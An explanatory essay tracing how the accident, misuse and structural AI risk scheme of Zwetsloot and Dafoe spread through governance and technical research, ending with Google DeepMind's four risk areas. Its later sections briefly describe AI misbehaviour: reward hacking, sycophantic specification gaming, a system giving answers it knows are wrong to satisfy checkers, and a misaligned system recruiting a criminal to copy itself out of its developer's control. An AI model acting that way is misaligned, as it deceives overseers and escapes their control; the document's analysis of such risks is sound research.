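# Whether technical researchers, funders and community forums adopted the accident, misuse and structural risk scheme

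## The 2019 article and the two-part division it set out to enlarge

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by cause, and for some years they usually used two categories. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone fakes a recording of a politician. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article published in February on the national security site Lawfare, that these categories left out a third kind of cause, the incentives and environments in which people build and use AI. Risk that arises from those conditions, and that changing one person's or one system's behaviour would not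 remove, is now called structural risk. Accident, misuse and structural risk make up the three-part scheme.

The scheme became familiar to governance researchers, who study policy, institutions and international relations around AI. Its reach is harder to establish among technical researchers, who work on the behaviour, training, testing and oversight of AI systems, and among AI companies, funders and community forums.

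### The division before 2019

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division into accidents and misuse "a prevailing approach in the field". They cited introductory discussions of AI and comments by scholars and journalists, rather than a count of papers. The older literature mostly supports their claim.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was deciding whether to fund work on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summed up the dangers as "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". The document also discussed nuclear deterrence, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would later use as their best-developed case of a structural effect. Open Philanthropy reasoned that deterrence could become less stable if one country merely expected another to automate much of its military strategy. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the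 technology company Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy discussed it alongside weapons and social control, which grouped it with misuse.

Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the same organisation in May 2016, used the labels "misuse risks" and "accident risks". It also included a category called "other risks" for changes that come from the widespread use of AI, such as lost jobs and greater inequality.

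A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can follow when people design an AI system badly and put it to use. Others borrowed this definition. The six authors, four of whom worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, wrote for machine learning researchers who might want problems to experiment on. They sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate each of five problems.

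The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for finishing its task may knock over a vase because that is quicker, which Amodei and colleagues called a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision, which they called reward hacking. The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. The robot could learn what to keep and what to throw away by asking the office staff whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every sweet wrapper. Learning can also go wrong when the objective is correct. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (the problem of safe exploration), or it may carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

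All five problems lend themselves to remedies in the design or training of the system. Amodei and colleagues said that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they set those subjects aside. They did borrow from economics the idea of negative externalities, which are harms that fall on someone other than the person who causes them, and observed that side effects matter as a proxy for these. Where an economist might propose a tax or a liability rule, they suggested a machine that understands the interests of the people around it. The paper was still a reference point in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* described its taxonomy as "commonly cited" and compared three of the definitions with real cases to look for what existing frameworks had missed.

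Lee Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, urged people worried about AI to use the term "AI accidents" more widely. He posted the essay on a forum for effective altruism, a movement concerned with where money and effort do the most good. He thought "AI risk" made newcomers picture science fiction, whereas everybody accepts that machines have accidents. The term "AI accidents" would put a car crash and a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine on one scale, so sceptics and worriers would disagree only about how far up the scale to look.

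The replies were mixed. One commenter said the phrase brought to mind robots crashing into things. Another objected that an accident is a departure from a system's normal operation, while the worry about advanced AI was that its normal operation would do the damage. A third pointed out that the AI company DeepMind had sorted risks into "misuse and unintended consequences", which is the two-part division in slightly different words. The commenters argued about whether "accident" suited machines with badly chosen goals and hardly discussed the incentives of the people who build them.

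In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) treated misuse at length. It defined malicious use loosely, as any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". Its 26 authors drew on a workshop held in Oxford the year before and covered three areas of security. They expected automated hacking and more convincing phishing messages in digital security, drone attacks in physical security, and surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video in political security. Their proposals, which borrowed heavily from computer security, included hiring people to attack a system before an enemy does, reporting weaknesses responsibly, and assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. They distinguished their work on intentional harm from the AI safety literature, which they said dealt with unintended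 harm.

Brundage and colleagues recognized the gap this left. Their statement of scope excludes mass unemployment and other indirect effects, as well as "system-level threats" that come from actors with no malice. It gives two examples of such threats: competing groups that cut corners on safety in a "race to the bottom", and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They called these threats real, important and urgent, but left them for others to address. Dafoe was a co-author, so a year before the Lawfare article he had already endorsed a short list of risks that the misuse category could not cover.

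Even the border between accidents and misuse was uncertain. Writers disagreed about where to put algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups worse than others without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues mentioned it as an "unintentional" form of misuse, while Sharkey counted racist algorithms as accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote of "accidental" bias. This was partly because "misuse" can mean either use with bad intent or merely bad use. The 2019 article took the wider meaning, use of AI "in an unethical manner", with malice as the clearest case. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later narrowed it to use for "some malicious purpose".

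Not everyone in the field sorted risks this way. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, divided them into misalignment risks and strategic risks. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Dewey used "strategic risks" for those that depend on how governments and other powerful actors respond to the prospect of very capable AI. He thought the effective altruism community had historically given strategic risks less emphasis.

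The nearest forerunner of the Lawfare article is Dafoe's own research agenda of August 2018. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, assigned the technical questions of how to build AI to the field of AI safety, and gave AI governance the institutions and contexts around the building and the use. He listed four sources of catastrophe:

- totalitarian rule made durable by surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons;
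- war between great powers, including war that nobody planned;
- superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values;
- a slow loss of values as each competitor gives up what it cares about to keep pace with the rest.

Dafoe added that systems with the wrong aims were probably much more dangerous if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety work takes time and money. He treated all four dangers as externalities, and thought good institutions were nearly both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. He thanked Zwetsloot, among others. His account already contains most of the substance of the 2019 article, though he did not sort the four dangers by whether they were accidents or misuse.

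### The argument of the article

Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that the misuse and accident headings had both been useful, but argued that each tends to focus attention on the last step in the chain of causes that leads to a harm. For misuse, that is the person who used the technology badly, and for accidents, the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on the same step, with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. They argued that the chain is often much longer, and that a policymaker who follows it back will find more places to intervene.

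This complaint is a little unfair to the accident literature. Amodei and colleagues traced harm back from the robot's behaviour to a faulty objective or poor training data. Karnofsky went further and warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might take too few precautions. The complaint does hold on a narrower point, since the accident writers mostly did not study the designer's circumstances.

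Zwetsloot and Dafoe then argued that a technology can create risk by changing the situation people are in, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as intended. Railway schedules interlocked, so a country that wanted to mobilise its army had to decide quickly and mobilise completely. On one prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that many attribute to defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, so the example illustrates such a cause better than it shows how common such causes are.

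The argument is most exact in its counterfactuals, the changes that would have made harm less likely. Under misuse, harm becomes less likely if a malicious individual has different motives or no access to the technology. Under accidents, it becomes less likely if an engineer is more patient, competent or cautious. Both of these older headings rest on the assumption that changing one agent's behaviour would cut the risk significantly. On the structural view, such a change would leave the risk about the same in many situations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The word "structural" comes from social science, which contrasts structure with the agency of individuals.

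The qualifier "in many situations" matters because the article does not claim that the one-agent remedy always fails. It is an essay for a general policy audience and has no data on how often the remedy fails. It keeps the older headings and asks analysts to "complement" their attention to misuse and accidents with a structural perspective, the habit of asking how incentives and environments contribute to any risk, including accidents and misuse.

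That habit means asking about influence in two directions. The first is from AI to structure, where the question is whether AI could pressure decision-makers, even competent and well-meaning ones, into harmful or risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike and allow it to hit back. AI might improve data collection and processing so much that an enemy could track, and perhaps destroy, missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A state that feared this would be tempted to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war, even if the fighting involved no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario is, but it isolates their point well because the risk arises without a malfunctioning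 machine or a malicious user.

The 2019 article also gave shorter examples from other fields. If AI helps attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, states have more reason to break into one another's networks in advance. If AI favours large companies, it may lead to monopoly. AI may also displace workers by making it more attractive to replace labour with capital, or reduce privacy by making data easier to collect and sell. Karnofsky had listed job losses among his "other risks" three years earlier. The 2019 article explained job losses and nuclear instability in the same way, as results of a change in the environment in which people interact and compete.

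In the other direction, from structure to AI, existing markets, institutions and rivalries can cause harms that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. The article's main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car, which the article traces partly to pressures inside and outside the company. Its military example comes from Bob Work, a policymaker who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Better engineering would not remove that reason to accept the risk.

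Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such incentives through regulation and liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the usual obstacle to this was regulators who lack money or competence. Between countries, no higher authority can impose rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that safety is a political challenge as well as a technical one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made two recommendations. The first was to involve social scientists and historians, who study outcomes such as segregation, war and climate change that can come about without anyone wanting them. Until then, people worried about misuse had been looking to experts in fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, and people worried about accidents had been looking to machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also criticised their own profession, saying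 that social scientists outside economics had, with some exceptions, been slow to take an interest in AI.

The article's second recommendation was to spend more time on collective norms and institutions, since no single company or country can change a situation that pushes all of them towards risk. This would require a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish those who cross them. Meeting these conditions would still not guarantee success, but the article cited two treaties as grounds for some optimism: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

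Neither recommendation gives a machine learning researcher an experiment to run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described five problems and proposed experiments for each, whereas the Lawfare article raised a set of questions and said that people from other disciplines should help answer them.

### The authors and their first readers

The idea came from a small, closely connected group. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. According to GovAI, he founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. It became an independent non-profit in 2021. Dafoe later co-wrote work on AI risk at Google DeepMind. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, a research affiliate of GovAI and a research fellow at Georgetown University. He had also been a policy analyst at OpenAI,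 according to CSIS, a Washington think tank he later joined.

Zwetsloot's post at Georgetown was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which analyses the security implications of AI and other new technologies for policymakers. CSET opened publicly on 28 February 2019, seventeen days after the article appeared (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Open Philanthropy, which also supported GovAI, gave CSET a $55 million grant. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described the grant as enough to create the largest American centre on AI and policy.

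GovAI was much smaller, with five full-time researchers by the count in its report for 2018. In that report, it described the *Malicious Use* report as "incubated and largely prepared" by itself and its parent institute. The group that did most to define the misuse heading therefore also declared the headings incomplete a year later.

In their acknowledgements, Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked seven colleagues: Emefa Agawu, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung and Michael Page. Brundage, Flynn, Garfinkel and Page had co-written the *Malicious Use* report. Flynn had been GovAI's founding assistant director, according to Brookings, and later went to CSET. Askell, Brundage and Page had each worked at OpenAI by the end of 2019, so one leading AI company had people who knew the idea from the start. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thanked OpenAI for institutional support.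 None of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is on the list, although Dafoe had thanked two of them, Amodei and Chris Olah, in his research agenda six months before. Technical researchers were in contact with this group, but the people credited with helping to shape this argument came mainly from the policy side.

The article appeared in Lawfare, whose readers follow law and national security, rather than in the conferences and journals where machine learning researchers read one another's work. In its report for 2019, GovAI listed the article under "Op-Eds & other Public Work", separately from its academic publications.

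GovAI's summary in that report also changed the argument in two places. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described a prevailing approach "in the field", which GovAI changed to "in the AI safety field", making it clearer that the criticism was aimed at the technical community. They had also mostly recommended a perspective, and used the phrase "structural risks" only in their closing paragraph. Within a year of the article, GovAI, their own institution, was using the phrase to name "a third, perhaps more important, source of risk".

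## Three views of how widely the scheme was adopted

No published study seems to measure how far the three-part scheme spread beyond GovAI, so the extent is hard to say. Nobody appears to have counted the article's citations by field or asked a sample of AI researchers which categories they use.

The scattered evidence is consistent with three views. On the confinement view, the scheme stayed with the governance researchers who produced it. On the relabelling view, the idea spread widely under other names. On the division-of-labour view, technical researchers accepted structural risk as a real category but left it to people better placed to work on it. Hardly anyone has defended any of these views at length in print, so the strongest version of each has to be pieced together from passing remarks and from how authors sort risks.

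### Four signs of uptake

Four signs can substitute for the missing measurement of adoption. They were chosen for this question rather than taken from an established standard, and a different list might give somewhat different answers.

- An author cites the 2019 article.
- An author uses its three headings, with or without a citation.
- An author uses the third idea under another name.
- A person or organisation directs work or money to structural causes.

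A citation is the weakest of these signs, since it may show only that someone went looking for taxonomies. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the Lawfare article among more than eighty references, which is little evidence of the article's influence. Using the scheme's headings shows more commitment. Structural risk under another name is the hardest sign to read, because someone has to judge whether two differently worded ideas are the same. Work and money are the strongest signs because they require the most commitment, although a funder could pay for research on arms races without having heard of the scheme.

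If the confinement view is right, citations of the scheme and headings based on it should be common in governance papers and rare in technical ones. On the relabelling view, citations and headings are irrelevant, and the evidence to look for is the same idea under other names. If the division-of-labour view is right, technical authors should name the category but work on other things, while other people do the work in that category and receive the funding for it.

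### How governance researchers used the scheme

Assessing the confinement view requires knowing how often governance researchers used the three headings themselves. If they seldom did, the absence of those headings from technical papers would reveal little about technical researchers.

The clearest use of all three categories at GovAI is by Schuett (2022), a legal scholar. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* analyses the part of the European Union's draft AI law that would require providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process. Its introduction names accident, misuse and structural risks in a single sentence, and the footnotes cite separate sources for each. For accidents he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a brief from CSET, and for misuse the *Malicious Use* report. For structural risks he still cites only the Lawfare article, a short piece for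 a general policy audience published nearly four years earlier.

Schuett then said that organisations which develop and deploy AI need to manage these risks, and he made no exception for structural ones. This is slightly at odds with the 2019 argument that structural risk often stays about the same when one organisation behaves better. But a legal duty that binds every provider changes the incentives they all face, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described such regulation as the usual remedy within a country. Schuett did not make this connection in his introduction. He used the headings to show how wide the range of risks is, and organised the article around the provision's purpose, scope, requirements and enforcement.

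*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) discussed the scheme at greater length. It explained each category and credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe with introducing the third, structural risk. It also suggested that people who picture AI as an ecology of many systems, or as a general-purpose technology, are better placed to study structural risk than people who picture a single superintelligence. Kilian (2024) devoted a whole paper, *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, to structural risk and was still revising it in May 2025.

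Other governance texts used only two categories, accidents and misuse. Arnold and Toner wrote *AI Accidents* (2021) for CSET, where Zwetsloot worked when the Lawfare article appeared. The brief discusses deliberate misuse in one paragraph and accidents in the rest, and it does not cite the article. Its three-part framework, which came from researchers at DeepMind, classifies only accidents. A system may fail because it meets unfamiliar inputs (robustness), because it pursues something subtly different from what its designer wanted (specification), or because people cannot monitor or control it (assurance).

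Structural causes are nevertheless prominent in the brief. Arnold and Toner put "competitive pressure" first among five factors that make severe accidents more likely. They argued that companies, militaries and governments that fear falling behind will deploy faulty systems or cut corners on testing. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. An endnote quotes Bob Work, the official whom the Lawfare article had also quoted, on how the United States would respond if its competitors built machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Arnold and Toner thus examined the structural causes of accidents without using the word "structural". Their proposals were closer to traditional accident policy: sharing information about failures, more safety research, better standards and testing,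 and cooperation across borders.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) knew the scheme but chose not to use it in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. The paper advises governments and foundations that might support alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and recommends work that reduces "accident or misuse risks". A footnote lists the Lawfare article among three taxonomies that are more complete. It defines structural risk and leaves it out of scope, but adds that many of the paper's points could apply to structural risk too.

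Their definition keeps the half of the original that covers how AI shapes the competitive environments around it, and omits the half that covers how those environments shape AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* also defines structural risk by only the first half. The omitted half explains the Uber crash, where engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the car's emergency brake. Researchers who work on accidents would also have more reason to read about this half than the other.

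Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), a team that included GovAI researchers, described something close to structural risk in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They traced a chain from the development of an AI capability through its diffusion and use to a first harm and then a wider impact, and asked what society can do once a capability is already in circulation. At the point of use, they distinguished only between "misuse" and "accident", but one of their three worked examples fits neither word well. In that example, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or more effective, until machines make high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human is in a position to oversee them.

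Bernardi and colleagues observed that this may happen "without any individual intending harm", and they cited Dafoe's 2018 research agenda as one source for the worry. Their example is a structural risk, though they didn't call it one. Unlike Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who had worked back from a harm to its causes, they started with the use of a system and traced its consequences.

CSET has since published something closer to a third heading. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of AI harm reports, and checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents. One of the six is "integration harm", which arises when a system works as intended and nobody misuses or attacks it. At the coffee chain Starbucks, for example, a scheduling algorithm matched shifts to predicted customer demand,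 as intended, but left staff with hours that kept changing at short notice.

This is very close to what the Lawfare article said about railways. But it fails the article's counterfactual test, because Starbucks could have prevented the harm on its own by giving weight to its workers' needs. Hoffmann's recommended remedy, assessing likely impacts before deployment, also applies to one organisation at a time. And Hoffmann counted a harm only if it was directly linked to an AI system's behaviour, so the data would have excluded a nuclear crisis that AI had made more likely without being directly involved. Hoffmann acknowledged that an incident database misses harms that build up without a discrete event.

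Hoffmann did use the word "structural" elsewhere in the paper. Doctors in many American states must consult a program that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, and some fear losing their licences if they overrule it. Hoffmann attributed this to "structural forces", but listed the case under failures of human oversight. No known CSET text uses all three headings, though CSET has published a great deal and one may exist.

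These few texts are not a representative sample of governance research, but several come from GovAI and CSET, where uptake should have been strongest. They suggest that governance researchers knew the scheme, used it when they wanted a complete list of risks, and often used two headings for narrower work. The claim that "the scheme stayed with governance researchers" holds if it means that they knew the scheme, but it would go too far to say that they organised their work around it.

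A defender of the confinement view could reasonably reply that a CSET brief about accidents need not discuss nuclear deterrence. But the same is true of a machine learning paper about reward hacking. A defender who excuses the omission at CSET therefore cannot count it as evidence that technical researchers did not adopt the scheme.

### The case that the scheme stayed with governance researchers

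Much still supports the confinement view, including the kind of work the article described. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that accident researchers try to make systems interpretable, so that people can understand something of their behaviour, and robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances. Both aims lend themselves to experiments. Under the structural heading, the article listed questions, such as whether a technology makes it harder to tell aggressive actors from defensive ones, or makes competition look more like a contest with a single winner. An engineer could agree that these questions matter without knowing how to work on them. Few engineers would have come across the article on a national security site, and its call for social scientists and historians gave them little professional reason to follow it up.

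David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who attacked the division into accidents and misuse in a 2023 forum post, called the AI safety community "surprisingly unreceptive" in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that ignoring structural causes had led the community to make predictable mistakes, such as being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competition. He regarded the resulting problems as social dilemmas, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off, and he argued that foreseeing such a problem is not enough to prevent it.

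This is only Krueger's impression, and he offered no count to support it. He is also an exception to his complaint, since he is a technical researcher who took structural causes seriously.

The article did leave engineers something to measure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether a technology creates new trade-offs between a system's safety and its performance. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by making a system aligned, and in another comment Krueger raised it as a possible reason why companies might not adopt alignment techniques that work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not propose an experiment, but a researcher could follow up their question by measuring how much a given safety method reduces performance. The result would bear directly on the incentives that developers face.

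### The case that the idea spread under other names

According to the relabelling view, researchers take up a distinction, rename it to suit their readers, and stop citing its source after a few years. If that happened with this scheme, a search for the phrase "structural risk" or for citations of the Lawfare article will miss most of the uptake.

The evidence for this is a change in how people introduce the subject. Between 2015 and 2018 the usual list had two items, sometimes with a leftover category such as Karnofsky's "other risks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers, lists misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which it ties to widespread deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and it shares some of the 2019 article's reasoning as well as its layout. It sorts risks by whether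 the main responsibility lies with people who use AI as a tool, with the AI system itself, or with complex interactions that create threats "no single actor intended". This sorting is meant to help identify where to intervene, which is also why Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to follow the causal chain further back.

The renaming has changed what some of the categories cover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, "misalignment" means an AI system pursuing goals that differ from what people intended, which is narrower than "accident". A self-driving car that misreads the road has an accident while pursuing the goal its makers gave it. The third category may have changed too. If it covers whatever arises from complex interactions, it could come to include everything that does not fit elsewhere, as "other risks" did in 2016. This is a practical problem because *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports, from an analysis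 of more than 1,600 documented risks, that many do not fit cleanly into any single category. The 2019 idea was more specific because it rested on a claim about incentives and about what would happen if one agent behaved differently.

Similarity also doesn't prove that one scheme came from the other. Brundage and colleagues had written of "system-level threats" a year before the Lawfare article, and economists had long used "systemic risk" for failures that spread through a financial system. Anyone who thought about companies racing each other and people losing jobs could have added a third heading without drawing on the article. The relabelling view can still be right that the idea became common, but showing that the three-part scheme made it common would require evidence that later schemes drew on it.

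### The case for a division of labour

On the division-of-labour view, technical researchers did little about structural risk, but this was not neglect. The 2019 article asked for other kinds of expert, so a machine learning researcher who found it convincing might reasonably leave the job to them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, named structural risks and then set them aside as "much harder for an AI developer to address". Guest and colleagues had made a similar choice from the governance side, so engineers are not the only ones who name the category and move on. The choice is also sensible, because someone trained to study the inside of a neural network would probably design a poor treaty and would lose research time doing so.

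However, if technical researchers leave structural causes to social scientists, and nobody pays social scientists to study them, the work does not get done. Krueger made roughly this objection to someone who doubted that such problems needed more attention. He took the argument to be that other people will address a problem if it is real, so "we don't need to", and he called it fallacious.

The two kinds of work may also be hard to separate, as Guest and colleagues showed with what they called the dangerous valley problem. A developer that releases a faulty system usually bears only part of the damage, so it will accept a higher chance of disaster than society should. Alignment research is good if it lowers that chance far enough. If it lowers it only partway, the system becomes safe enough that the developer wants to release it, but it is still too dangerous for the release to benefit anyone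 else.

For example, suppose that releasing a system would bring the developer a gain of 5 and benefit nobody else, and that a disaster would mean a loss of 10 for the developer and 100 for society as a whole, including the developer. On average, release benefits the developer if the chance of disaster is below 50 per cent, but it benefits society only if the chance is below 5 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent, the developer does not release the system and no harm follows. If alignment research then cuts the chance to 20 per cent, the developer releases it, and society faces an expected loss of 20 in return for a gain of 5.

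The research in this example succeeded technically but left society worse off, because of incentives the researchers had not studied. Guest and colleagues thought the problem was manageable and still wanted more alignment work. They recommended measures such as licences, which would let a regulator block a release that posed more risk than society was willing to accept, and limits on how many organisations could deploy systems in high-risk ways. Governments would be responsible for these measures, which fits the division-of-labour view. But the example also means that technical researchers cannot judge whether their work will help without knowing something about the incentives of the company that will use it.

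### Where the views part

The three views are partly compatible, since the scheme could have stayed with governance researchers while everyone else met a similar idea through other writers. Where the views conflict, the most direct test is what technical researchers wrote. If the confinement view is right, their papers would sort risks without mentioning incentives, whereas if the division-of-labour view is right, they would mention structural risk and give a reason for not addressing it.

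A second disagreement is over where later schemes got their third heading. If their writers developed it independently, the relabelling view is right that the idea appears in later schemes but wrong to count this as adoption of the original scheme. Funding matters most to the division-of-labour view, because grants for research on incentives and institutions would show that someone had taken over the work that engineers left. Technical and governance researchers read one another on the community forums, so the forums can be used to check Krueger's complaint that the safety community was unreceptive.

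The remaining disagreement is over what "structural" names, which affects what counts as adoption. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warned that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important "would have vague boundaries". Arnold and Toner used two headings and left out the structural one, so they did not adopt the term if it names a category. But if it names a way of looking at any risk, their discussion of competitive pressure and the 737 MAX does what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked analysts to do.

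## How technical researchers and AI companies sort risks

Shah and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how a technical team treats structural risk. Their April 2025 Google DeepMind paper is mostly about training methods, monitoring and security, but it also explains how they sorted risks and which ones they would not address. The paper covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system that matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought such systems could plausibly exist by 2030. They considered only severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole, and this limit affected which risks they kept.

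### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues described four areas:

- Misuse, where a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give answers that satisfy the people checking them, although it knows the answers are wrong.
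- Mistakes, where a short series of outputs causes harm and the system did not know that it would. An AI system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks, where harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

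In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether a risk would remain if one agent behaved differently. Shah and colleagues extended this counterfactual test to machines in their definition of structural risks, adding changes to a system's alignment and safety controls. They cited the 2019 article in their longer discussion of structural risks. The paper therefore shows two of the four signs of uptake, a citation and a heading.

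Zwetsloot and Dafoe had recommended structure as a perspective that analysts could apply to any risk, whereas Shah and colleagues made structural risk a separate area and left it out of scope. They warned that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's control, which would involve both misuse and misalignment. They divided the areas by remedy, because keeping dangerous abilities away from a hostile user takes different tools from overseeing a misaligned system.

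Their longer discussion defines structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. This definition depends on intention and speed rather than on what one agent could change, and it covers a different set of risks. One of their examples is a person who neglects real relationships for an AI companion, which that person could at least partly prevent by behaving differently. Another is the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which raises the question of how people should treat them but has no obvious connection with incentives. The 2019 article's example of nuclear deterrence fits this definition less well, because a state that strikes first in a crisis intends to strike, even if the technology that frightened it took years to develop.

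The examples in that discussion all concern what AI might do to individuals, societies or the balance between attack and defence. None concerns how competition affects the people who build AI, although a diagram in the paper lists incentives and culture as the main drivers of structural risk. Guest and colleagues had also kept the part of the 2019 argument about AI's effects on the world and dropped the part about how competition affects developers.

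Shah and colleagues were concerned about how competition affects AI companies' incentives, but they did not discuss this under the structural heading. Elsewhere in the paper, they described technical solutions as only half of the picture and wanted broad agreement on standards, so that competitive pressure would not cause a race to the bottom on safety. They hoped their paper would help build that agreement.

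The idea may have reached the paper through its authors. Dafoe, one of the scheme's inventors, is a co-author, though he is not marked as a core contributor. Three other co-authors, Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Scott Emmons, had commented on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the forum post that attacked the two-part division. Nothing in the paper shows who proposed the heading, so it could have come from Dafoe, from that debate or from somewhere else. Because Dafoe helped write the paper, it is weak evidence that technical researchers elsewhere had adopted the scheme.

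### How "accident" became "misalignment" and "mistakes"

None of the four areas has "accident" in its name. Shah and colleagues divided the old category according to what the AI system knew.

They used "know" in a very broad sense. A system is misaligned if it produces harmful outputs for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system does not have to be able to state the reason. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

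Misalignment can arise in two ways. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, an assistant may learn to praise whatever arguments its users like because the people rating its answers preferred ones that agreed with them. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that fits its training just as well as the intended one. If developers reward a programming system each time reviewers use its code, it may learn to get its code used rather than to write good code. The two goals can be hard to tell apart during training, but they lead to different behaviour once the system has more access and less supervision.

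Under these definitions, much of what Amodei and colleagues called accidents in 2016 counts as misalignment. One of their examples is an office robot that switches off its vision to avoid seeing any mess. This is misalignment because the robot is responding to a faulty reward, which is part of its training. A self-driving car hitting someone because of something it could not have known counts as a mistake. Algorithmic bias, which earlier writers placed under both accidents and misuse, counts as misalignment if part of the model lowers an applicant's score for belonging to a minority group.

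The new division suits people who run experiments on models. Shah and colleagues pointed out that researchers can assess misalignment, at least for particular inputs, by examining the model itself, but that for the other three areas they also need to look at where and how people use the model. Misalignment is therefore the part of the old accident category that a machine learning team can most easily study on its own.

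But the division also excludes many of the cases governance researchers had used to argue for structural causes. No machine knowingly worked against its designers in the Uber crash or the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. Similar failures of advanced AI would count as mistakes, structural risks or both, which the paper sets aside.

### The reasons for leaving two areas out

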